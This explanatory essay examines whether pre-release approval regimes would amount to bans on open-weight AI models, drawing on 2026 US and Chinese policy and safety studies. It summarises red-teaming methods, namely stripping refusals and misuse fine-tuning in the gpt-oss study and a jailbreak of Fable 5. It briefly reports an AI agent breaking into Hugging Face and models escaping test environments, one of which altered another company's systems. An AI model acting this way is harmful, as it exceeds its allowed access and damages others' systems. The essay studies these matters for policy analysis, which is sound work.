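On 12 July 2026 Lambert forecast that the US government would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open model "meaningfully above" the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected this within six months (by 12 January 2027) because open models follow closed ones so closely. He thought the first models affected would most likely be Chinese. He reasoned that an open model would soon match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials, and that the new federal review would flag it.

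The forecast is harder to check because the three models he named differ in capability. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, Opus 4.8 scores 157.7 and GLM-5.2 scores 152.0. Kimi K3, announced four days after the forecast, is well above GLM-5.2 and slightly below the other two. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* confirms that Moonshot published the model's weights. Their release counts against the forecast if GLM-5.2 is the threshold, but hardly at all if GPT-5.5 is.

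GLM-5.3 is a second test. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights in August while it finished safety work. Z.ai chose to wait, so this isn't the kind of delay Lambert predicted. By mid-October Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for cyber skills, so the delay seems to have been short.

Policymakers in Washington responded to Kimi K3 by raising the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. But in August the White House's voluntary review did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. By late October no ban or indefinite delay of the kind Lambert described had come to light. The forecast still has more than two months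 to run, but it looks unlikely to come true in time.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, expects the government to discourage the use of Chinese open models rather than ban them. According to The Decoder's report of his view, the Federal Reserve could, for example, warn about possible backdoors, and banks would then avoid the models on their own. No threshold protects against this, since the warning could apply to Chinese companies' models of any size.

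### Whether existing models are enough

If a regime did freeze the open frontier, its defenders could say that nobody would lose anything they already have. Someone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep running it for as long as they like, an assurance that customers of a closed model don't have. AISI counts this among the benefits of open models, because it gives users a dependable base that the provider can't change or withdraw.

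Lambert objects that businesses built on open models need those models to keep improving. A company that helps customers fine-tune open models, for instance, has to compete with closed models that improve every few months. If the best open model stayed at Kimi K3's 157.3 while the closed frontier rose by 14 points a year, the 5-point gap would grow to 19 points after one year and 33 after two. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and its GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, are roughly 14 points apart.

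Recent history supports him. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek R1, the open model celebrated in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic so much money. If an approval regime had frozen open models at R1's level, everyone could have kept using R1, but it would have supported much less business than the newer models can.

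Not every user needs a frontier model. A firm that sorts insurance claims with an open model may still be satisfied with the same model in 2030, especially if it is cheap. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on the cyber tasks that both models always solved.

A freeze on new models wouldn't entirely stop old ones from improving either. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 without training a new base model, and other companies could try the same with any weights they already have. Whether they could publish the results would depend on when an adapted copy counts as a new model. SB 1047's $10 million minimum would have exempted small adapters. Under a fixed capability line with no such exemption, anyone who improved an old model enough to cross the line would need approval.

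## Approval on the ground that a dangerous capability is absent

A safeguard is useful only if the model has a dangerous capability to restrain. A reviewer can therefore approve open weights because the model lacks such a capability, without giving any credit to its safeguards. Model B, which stays harmless even after hostile fine-tuning, would pass on this ground. Defenders of approval regimes can use this argument to answer critics even about models above the threshold.

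Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took this position in a statement on the company's website in July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wrote that whether open models add risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

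The critics' argument does prejudge whether pre-release approval amounts to a ban. But to refute it, defenders of approval need a test that some open-weight models can pass and whose results a careful reviewer has good reason to believe.

### How such a review would work

A full review might have six steps:

1. Choose the threats to test for, and set a danger line for each.
2. Remove the model's refusals and any other safeguards.
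3. Train the model for misuse, with a stated budget and the tools an attacker would have.
4. Measure it against the danger line.
5. Compare it with models that people can already download.
6. Add a margin for errors in the tests and for later improvements.

The UK AI Security Institute considers worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning a crucial step before an open release. Its researchers' best guess is that the most important tools for managing open models are careful selection of training data and full-access audits, in which auditors can alter the weights as well as query the model.

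How much help from a model is too much depends on the other obstacles an attacker faces. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the hard limits on weapons of mass destruction go beyond text and include practical skill, laboratory access, materials and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. If so, a model that does well in a written exam on pathogens may still be far from dangerous. But a model might also help with practical work, for instance by working out from a description why an experiment failed. Tests of laboratory troubleshooting are therefore probably more informative than tests of recall.

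The budget in step 3 should match that of the attackers for whom downloading the model makes a difference. The reviewer's main concern is attackers who could improve a model but couldn't build one. Someone with $1,000 can do only a little fine-tuning, and a government that can train its own frontier model hardly needs anyone else's.

Here is how the numbers might look for Model B, on the earlier scale of dangerous capability with a limit of 60:

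| | Score |
|---|---|
| As released, with refusals | 5 |
| After removing the refusals | 33 |
| After training for misuse | 40 |
| With 5 points added for errors in the tests | 45 |
| With 10 more points for two years of better techniques | 55 |

Model B passes. If the reviewer wanted the margin to last four years, the final score would be 65 and the same model would fail. How long the margin should last depends on how soon people will be able to download better models, because Model B adds little risk after that.

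### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The nearest thing to an open model passing such a review is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as it could before release. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is little evidence of how the model would behave after someone altered it.

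OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, harmful training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and the training software that OpenAI uses for its own models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability.

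The researchers then trained separate versions for biology and cyberattacks. They trained the biology version on web-search tasks, specialist questions, and laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted mistakes. They trained the cyber version on 264 exercises from hacking competitions and blocked every website they could find that contained the solutions.

The threshold for danger was the level OpenAI calls "High". A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared it with three leading open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how gpt-oss performed after it was trained for misuse.

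| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that biologists rarely write down | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
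| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment went wrong | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Virology, molecular biology and related skills | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Breaking into deliberately flawed systems | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Carrying out an attack from start to finish | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

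On the Gryphon test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version with its refusals removed outscored human experts. Testers therefore had to remove the refusals before they could measure the model's capability. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, despite extra training on that task.

Training the model for cyberattacks hardly helped. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4 per cent of the time. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional challenges. Someone searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably set off an alarm.

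OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. It also reports that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI thought that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download.

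The comparison with other open models was probably too harsh on gpt-oss, because the researchers trained only their own model for misuse. DeepSeek R1 might have scored higher after the same training. The comparison with the danger line could be too lenient, because it relies heavily on o3, and OpenAI had drawn the line, decided that o3 was below it, and stood to gain from the release. The margin may also have been small, since in July 2025 the company had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution.

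Outsiders contributed to the study but could not stop the release. SecureBio worked with OpenAI on its four tests, and the evaluation group METR was among those that gave feedback. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the decision rested on OpenAI's internal framework, without external oversight. They also call its comparison with existing models a moving target, since those models keep improving.

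The gpt-oss case shows that a developer can carry out most of the six steps at a cost a large company can bear, and that a capable open model in 2025 could fall below a danger threshold that wasn't absurdly lenient. It isn't an example of a government approving an open model. But a critic who says no open model could pass has to explain why a regulator would reject this kind of evidence, or why developers couldn't produce it for later models.

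### Whether later releases followed the example

Other developers have been slow to copy OpenAI's evaluations. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Their models may have been just as safe, but a reviewer would have had no evidence of that.

Meta used two grounds for release in 2026. In June, its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) cited the model's excellent record of refusing hazardous chemistry and biology requests as a reason to release it within the Meta AI service. That ground would be nearly worthless for an open model. In August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the chemical and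 biological risk as moderate or lower.

A rating like that could support approval on the ground that the capability is absent, but only if the testers had removed the model's refusals and trained it for misuse. If they had tested it as released, it might resemble gpt-oss before those changes, with a score of zero that a few hours of training would change. The gpt-oss study still seems to be the fullest published example of testing a model this way.

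### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from acquiring a dangerous capability. OpenAI made a modest attempt with gpt-oss by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. This had little effect. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way.

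O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more thoroughly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on general text, with and without material on dangerous biology. To build their filters, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects such as enhanced viruses. The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. A looser version passed suspect documents in the final stage to a second program, which judged their content and let about half through. This two-step filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model.

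The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on two passes through the 24,453 documents. This took about 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens (short pieces of text) and 17 hours on two powerful processors. The filtered models still did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology. Defences that developers add after training had failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. One such defence, called circuit breaking, quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge.

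The researchers found no loss of general ability in the filtered models, which did as well as before on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge of subjects other than biology. But a filter that removes every document with two suspicious words also removes harmless science, and O'Brien and colleagues caution that this may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

The protection failed when someone supplied the missing facts. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when each came with a summary of the biology paper that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

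How much this matters depends on how hard the facts are to find. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who can find the right paper with a search tool can read it without a model. That is less reassuring when the user is a novice who wouldn't understand the paper, or when a project needs facts from 50 papers put together in the right order. A reviewer should therefore test a filtered model with web access and many relevant documents, as well as closed-book.

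An attacker can also try to teach the model the knowledge it missed, but good teaching material may be expensive. The documents and questions used in this study cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Documents with real instructions might be much harder to produce.

The models in the study were also weak by 2025 standards and lacked the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The study is good evidence that filtering training data can keep a small model from learning a subject, but it can't establish that a frontier model with the same gaps would be safe to release.

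### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering the training data keeps dangerous knowledge out of the developer's own copy of the model as well as the public one. A company that wanted to sell a model with virology expertise to vaccine makers and publish a harmless version for everyone else would have to train two models.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, proposes a way to get both from one training run. The method, GRAM, adds a small module of extra parameters for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module, which the developer can delete after training.

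Researchers tested GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Deleting modules gave almost the same result as training separate models on filtered text, and producing the five versions they compared took a fifth of the training compute. GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training text by subject. Incomplete labelling is a realistic condition because no developer can label everything correctly.

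A score of 0.6 on virology means that a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through its training. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects the model was supposed to lack, and filtering scored 0.85. Even 0.60 is far from zero, although some of that score reflects a general grasp of language rather than knowledge of viruses.

Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. If this worked for frontier models, it would weaken the critics' argument where it is strongest. The developer of Model C, the hypothetical frontier model with a dangerous capability, could sell the full version to vetted customers through an API and apply to publish a version without the sensitive modules, which the reviewer would test like any other model.

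Approval on this ground may not be so easy. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens in their hostile fine-tuning, roughly one six-hundredth as much as O'Brien and colleagues, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the missing ability. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters. The gap between the full and reduced versions grew with size, but larger reduced models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. Because a danger threshold is absolute, a large enough model might cross it even without the module. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products and isn't sure that it ever will.

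### Abilities that come with general skill

Biology suits these methods fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It seems to be much less effective against general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abusive text, which a model can learn from almost any part of its training data.

Hacking skill is probably fairly hard to remove from a model, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same ability as understanding and repairing one. A developer could delete every hacking manual from the training data and still have a model that can find an unchecked input and work out what would happen if someone exploited it. Removing that ability would ruin the model for ordinary programming, which is one of the main reasons people download open models.

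The modular work doesn't settle this. Roland and colleagues trained its cybersecurity module on research papers, then deleted the module and measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers. A model could do badly at that and still be good at breaking into computers. The researchers also warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a desirable one when the two overlap heavily.

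The gpt-oss study also suggests that cyber skill depends on general ability. Most of the model's failures had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, failed to use hints and abandoned promising approaches. Developers are trying to fix these weaknesses because they also make a model worse at office work. gpt-oss was therefore safe in this respect partly because of general weaknesses that its successors can't be assumed to share. By 2026 GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

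Removing a model's cyber skills would also hurt defenders. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on closed frontier models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the attack. Its staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own servers. A version with no knowledge of hacking would have helped them much less.

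If a regulator treats serious cyberattacks as a threat, few leading open models may qualify for approval on the ground that they lack a dangerous capability. The regulator could set a higher threshold, so that a model fails only if it gives attackers far more capability than defenders can cope with. It could also consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available, which would help a model that is no better at hacking than existing ones.

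The same problem may later arise in biology. Wallace and colleagues wrote that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level. A model that reasons well enough could perhaps work out some of what a filter had removed from its training data, or learn it quickly from a few papers. How much a model could recover in these ways is unknown, and only testing can show it for a particular model.

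### What the tests can miss

A skilled attacker may get more out of a model than testers do. Wallace and colleagues noted that their training material included no real flaws still unknown to software makers, that their tools were simpler than some other researchers had used, and that they didn't put back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues expect other attacks to extract more from their filtered models. One of their own attacks, which altered the signals inside a model while it processed a question, worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions.

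Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent. A model that had learned this trick, but no biology, would seem to know a good deal about the subject. They had to discard the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. A reviewer who used poorly designed tests could refuse to approve a harmless model.

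Even with good tests, a reviewer who approves enough models will eventually approve a dangerous one. Suppose a reviewer approves any model that is at least 95 per cent likely to have no dangerous capability, and approves 20 open models over a few years. If each model only just meets that standard and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is dangerous is about 64 per cent. Reducing that chance to about 10 per cent would require 99.5 per cent confidence in each model. With closed models, the reviewer could correct some of these mistakes later.

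The true figure should be lower, since many applicants' models would be far below the danger threshold. Even an imprecise test can show that a model which can't follow a simple laboratory protocol won't help anybody make a pathogen. A very demanding reviewer could therefore still approve weak open models, but might refuse all the strong ones, including some that are harmless.

### A narrow zone for open releases

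In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published a proposal that would use this kind of review to get more open models released. The leading American AI companies want an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against theft and other security threats. Under the proposal, companies would get this protection only if they published capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

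Part of the motive for the plan is competition with China. Chinese open models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*, which summarises the plan, describes the required releases as models that compete with Chinese ones.

Each model would have to be good enough to beat its Chinese rivals, safe enough to publish and no threat to the intellectual property of existing firms. The Manhattan Institute argues that a zone exists where a model can meet all three conditions, "even if it is narrow".

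The width of the safe zone above the best Chinese open model depends on where the danger line falls and how closely danger follows general ability. Suppose the best Chinese open model scores 70 on some scale of general ability, and an ordinary model becomes dangerous at 75. An American company could safely publish a model that scored from 71 to 74. If the Chinese model improved to 75, no ordinary model could both beat it and stay below the line. But if filtering or removable modules let a model reach 85 before it became dangerous, the company could safely publish one that scored from 76 to 84, a wider range than before.

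Under a standard of low marginal risk, some open-weight models could always be approved. This would keep American companies in the competition, but it would also mean approving models that are dangerous in absolute terms.

The condition about intellectual property could be the most restrictive of the three. American companies are reluctant to release the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to imitate a better one. A company might therefore not want to release a model even if it were safe enough to publish and good enough to compete.

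A developer normally wants its model to pass an evaluation. Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, however, a company that would rather keep its weights private might want its model to fail, especially if it could keep the antitrust protection anyway. The evaluator would then have to be independent enough to recognise a harmless model even when its developer called it dangerous.

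## How governments running reviews have treated open models

The United States and China both check some AI systems before the public can use them, and neither is known to have refused an open model. In 2026 the US government restricted closed models and left open ones out of its review, while China kept registering AI services and let its companies publish weights. One would expect refusals or delays if approval regimes tend to turn into bans on open-weight models, but neither country requires developers to get approval before publishing weights, so nobody has yet seen what happens to an open model under an approval regime.

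### The restrictions on closed models in June 2026

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review. Developers could give the government a new model up to 30 days before release, and officials would measure its hacking ability with classified tests. According to *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, the order forbids interpreting the review as mandatory licensing or a permit system for developing, publishing or distributing models. On that wording, premise 1 of the critics' argument is false, because no model has to pass the review.

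The government treated some closed models much more strictly that month. Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak that could get past the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable 5 and expose its hacking ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, and imposed export controls. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that the government ordered the company to block non-Americans from using the models. Anthropic found it too complicated to screen its users and took both models offline for everyone. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for its newest closed model, GPT-5.6.

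Dawn called these measures "de facto bans", which is too strong for GPT-5.6, since approved customers could use it. The phrase fits Anthropic's case better, because an order about foreign users left nobody with access. It is still unclear whether Anthropic couldn't have screened its users or just thought it too much trouble. The order was a de facto ban in the strict sense only if screening was impossible.

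Published weights could not meet either condition, because nobody can check the nationality of everyone who copies a file or get official approval for each of them. If the government required customer-by-customer approval for all models as capable as GPT-5.6, every open model at that level would fail because it was open. This is the critics' best evidence from the events of 2026. Officials who wanted a closed model taken down over one jailbreak would be unlikely to let a developer publish the same weights, since people could remove the refusals within minutes.

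But these were emergency measures, and the government had not published any standard for Anthropic or OpenAI to meet. Adam Gleave, who runs the research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that the process felt "very ad hoc". The measures also worked only because the developers still controlled access. A 90-minute deadline would have achieved nothing if thousands of people had already downloaded Fable 5.

The restrictions gave some customers a reason to switch to open models, which no government could take away from them. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. The restrictions came at the end of that period, so they can't explain much of the fall, and price probably mattered more.

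### Why open models were left out in August

The executive order gave officials 60 days to work out the details of the review. AFP reported in *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, published by The Standard, that the deadline passed on 1 August without an announcement. Three days later the White House showed a framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies but did not publish the text. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

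According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, and it defines neither condition clearly. During the review, the developer has to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

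The exemption also covers Chinese open models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A voluntary American review would probably have had little effect on them. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the review "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

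This was the second time in two years that American officials had treated open weights more leniently than closed ones. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that the rule did not apply to models whose weights were already public. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Unlike the 2026 review, it would have imposed a licensing requirement, though on exports rather than releases.

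The August exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the same meeting told companies the government was considering adding open models. On 12 August Wired reported that the White House planned to include open models once they reached the level of the most capable closed ones, such as Anthropic's Mythos class and GPT-5.6. Testing would still be voluntary. According to the iXBT article, this was only a plan for the following months, and the government had published no revised text, threshold or list of models.

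In August, exempting all open models from review would probably have had the same effect as reviewing only models at the level of GPT-5.6. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models at the time, scored slightly below even the older GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. The effects would differ once an open model reached the level of GPT-5.6, because the second rule would then require a review of that model. This might take only a few months if the threshold stayed the same.

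### What the government had adopted by late 2026

In September the framework was still secret. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. An open developer therefore could not reliably know what would trigger a review of its next model if the exemption ended.

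At the end of September, Trump created an AI task force, and the heads of several large AI companies signed a nonbinding accord with him that supports independent auditors and protections against cyber, biological and chemical threats. The signatories included Nvidia and Meta, which both publish open models. When the task force met in mid-November, its members discussed testing before release, which was still voluntary, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' summary of a Bloomberg report.

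By then the United States had a voluntary review and a voluntary accord, but no approval regime. It is unclear whether the exemption for open models was still in force, because no revised framework had become public. There were also no public reports that a developer had submitted an open model for review, or that officials had delayed or refused one. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none of this had happened, since what happens in a voluntary and secret review might never become public.

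American companies kept publishing weights. Meta released Muse Glimmer six days after the August meeting. Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used the release to call for "removing the hurdles" that American open models face.

Reflection AI asked in June for exemptions based on capability. In early October, it was running final safety tests on Beam, its first big open model. It planned to publish its own safety results alongside the weights, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the weights were out by 16 October.

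These releases count against the prediction that any government review will stop open models, but they don't show how officials would treat an open model as capable as Mythos. Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a laptop. Reflection claims only that Beam reasons about as well as GLM-5.2, and Beam trailed Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a test of command-line work. Both American models were probably well below the planned threshold. Lambert forecast a ban or an indefinite delay for more capable models than these.

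### Why removable safeguards can also be a reason not to review

Critics of approval regimes argue that open models would fail review because anyone can remove their safeguards. Others cite the same fact as a reason not to review open models at all. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested this as one likely reason for the August exemption, calling a government safety review "pretty toothless" if anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the exemption with a similar argument, that treating open and closed models identically would create paperwork without giving equal protection.

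Nobody outside the government knows whether this argument persuaded officials. The White House had not commented on the exemption, but Tech Brew guessed that officials were probably motivated more by wanting American companies to build open models that could compete with China's, and AFP thought so too. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had said in an interview that the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source". Nvidia and other companies had also been lobbying for open models, including in an industry letter that July.

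Still, the critics' reasoning has a gap. Removable safeguards lead to refusal only if the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable and a reviewer can block the release. In a voluntary scheme nobody can block it, so an official who learns that a model's safeguards will be removed can't do much about it and may decide not to test them.

The case for an exemption is also incomplete, because a review can test more than safeguards. The June order was about measuring hacking ability, which a model has whether or not it refuses to use it.

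An early warning could be useful even if the government could not stop the release. If officials found during the 30 days that the hypothetical Model C can break into a widely used program, they could tell the program's maker, which might fix the flaw before anyone can download the model. Early testing matters more for open weights because the developer of a closed model could still limit access after release.

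Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, rejects the argument for a different reason. He writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the possibility of removing safety features "is simply not a good reason for failing to put them in place". He points out that people can also remove closed models' safety features by fine-tuning, or get around them through distillation. This second point is weaker, because the developer of a closed model can still restrict fine-tuning, and a distilled model is a different and usually less capable one.

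MacCarthy is more convincing about accidents, which can happen even when nobody has removed a model's safeguards. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the tests version 1.1 would face just because people will be able to download it. Researchers he cites say the open model Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Most businesses that install an open model will probably leave its safeguards on, and a review could make such accidents less likely for them even if criminals remove the safeguards from their own copies.

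MacCarthy calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea", but he wants Congress to make reviews mandatory and to ban any dangerous model that fails. Hosting platforms and cloud companies would have to cut off access to a banned model. He admits that some people would still get copies, and compares this with gun laws, which governments enforce even though some criminals keep their guns. This approval regime would ban some open models, such as Model C, but not all of them.

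He also considers the present review "voluntary in name only", because a company that doesn't cooperate has to fear export controls or some other intervention. Anthropic's experience makes this believable for closed models. Open models differ after release because, as Cheung and Wang note, Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. But before release, an American developer's weights are as private as Anthropic's were, so officials who disliked a test result might try to use export controls then. That would make a voluntary review work much like an approval regime, though no such case is known.

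### What China reviews

China requires companies to register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The main regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023 and applies to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt.

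The authorities therefore review services, such as chatbots, and whoever runs a service has to register it. Z.ai has to register any chatbot it offers to people in China, but uploading the weights of GLM-5.2 to Hugging Face does not seem to require registration. If another Chinese company builds a public chatbot with those weights, that company has to register the chatbot. It can also filter the chatbot's answers and keep records of its users, which the publisher of the weights can't do for strangers who download them.

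The Chinese authorities also have different concerns. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher on Chinese technology policy, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the rules for AI services hosted in China are especially well developed for political censorship and monitoring. Officials can control what a registered chatbot tells people in China without controlling what someone in Brazil does with the same model.

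China shows that a country can require prior approval for AI services and still have open models. This doesn't refute the critics' argument, which is about approval for releasing a model. China doesn't require that approval, so its open models don't show whether a model could get it.

The Chinese government could still stop a release. Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, so officials don't seem to have held it up. But choosing not to intervene is different from testing and approving a model.

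### What might lead China to restrict open weights

Webster reports no decision to tighten the rules. He expects officials to curb open releases only when security risks they can't reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Those benefits are large now because open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and customers abroad.

He doubts that fear of political dissent will change their minds. The authorities already check the identity of internet users and monitor the main platforms, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Cyberattacks seem a more likely reason. An open model with Mythos's abilities could put Chinese systems at risk, and China's reputation would suffer if the model caused a disaster. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models at that level are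 considered risky, "China will also not want them to be open". Webster is less sure, because an attacker also needs skill and computing power, and he thinks officials will consider all of these together.

If a model were shown to have helped create a dangerous pathogen, officials might also impose new controls. They could require companies to filter their training data or train their models to refuse, and still allow open release. Training models to refuse would do little good once the weights were public, but filtering might help. Chinese models also trail the leading American ones, so officials may expect any serious trouble to appear in the United States first, in time to block the next Chinese release.

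Companies sometimes keep a model closed for their own reasons, so the lack of an open release doesn't prove that the government refused it. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, and Webster thinks this was most likely a business decision. Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its largest models with Qwen 3.8.

Cheung and Wang see the Chinese government moving towards stricter rules for the most capable models. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control:

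- Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would file details with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
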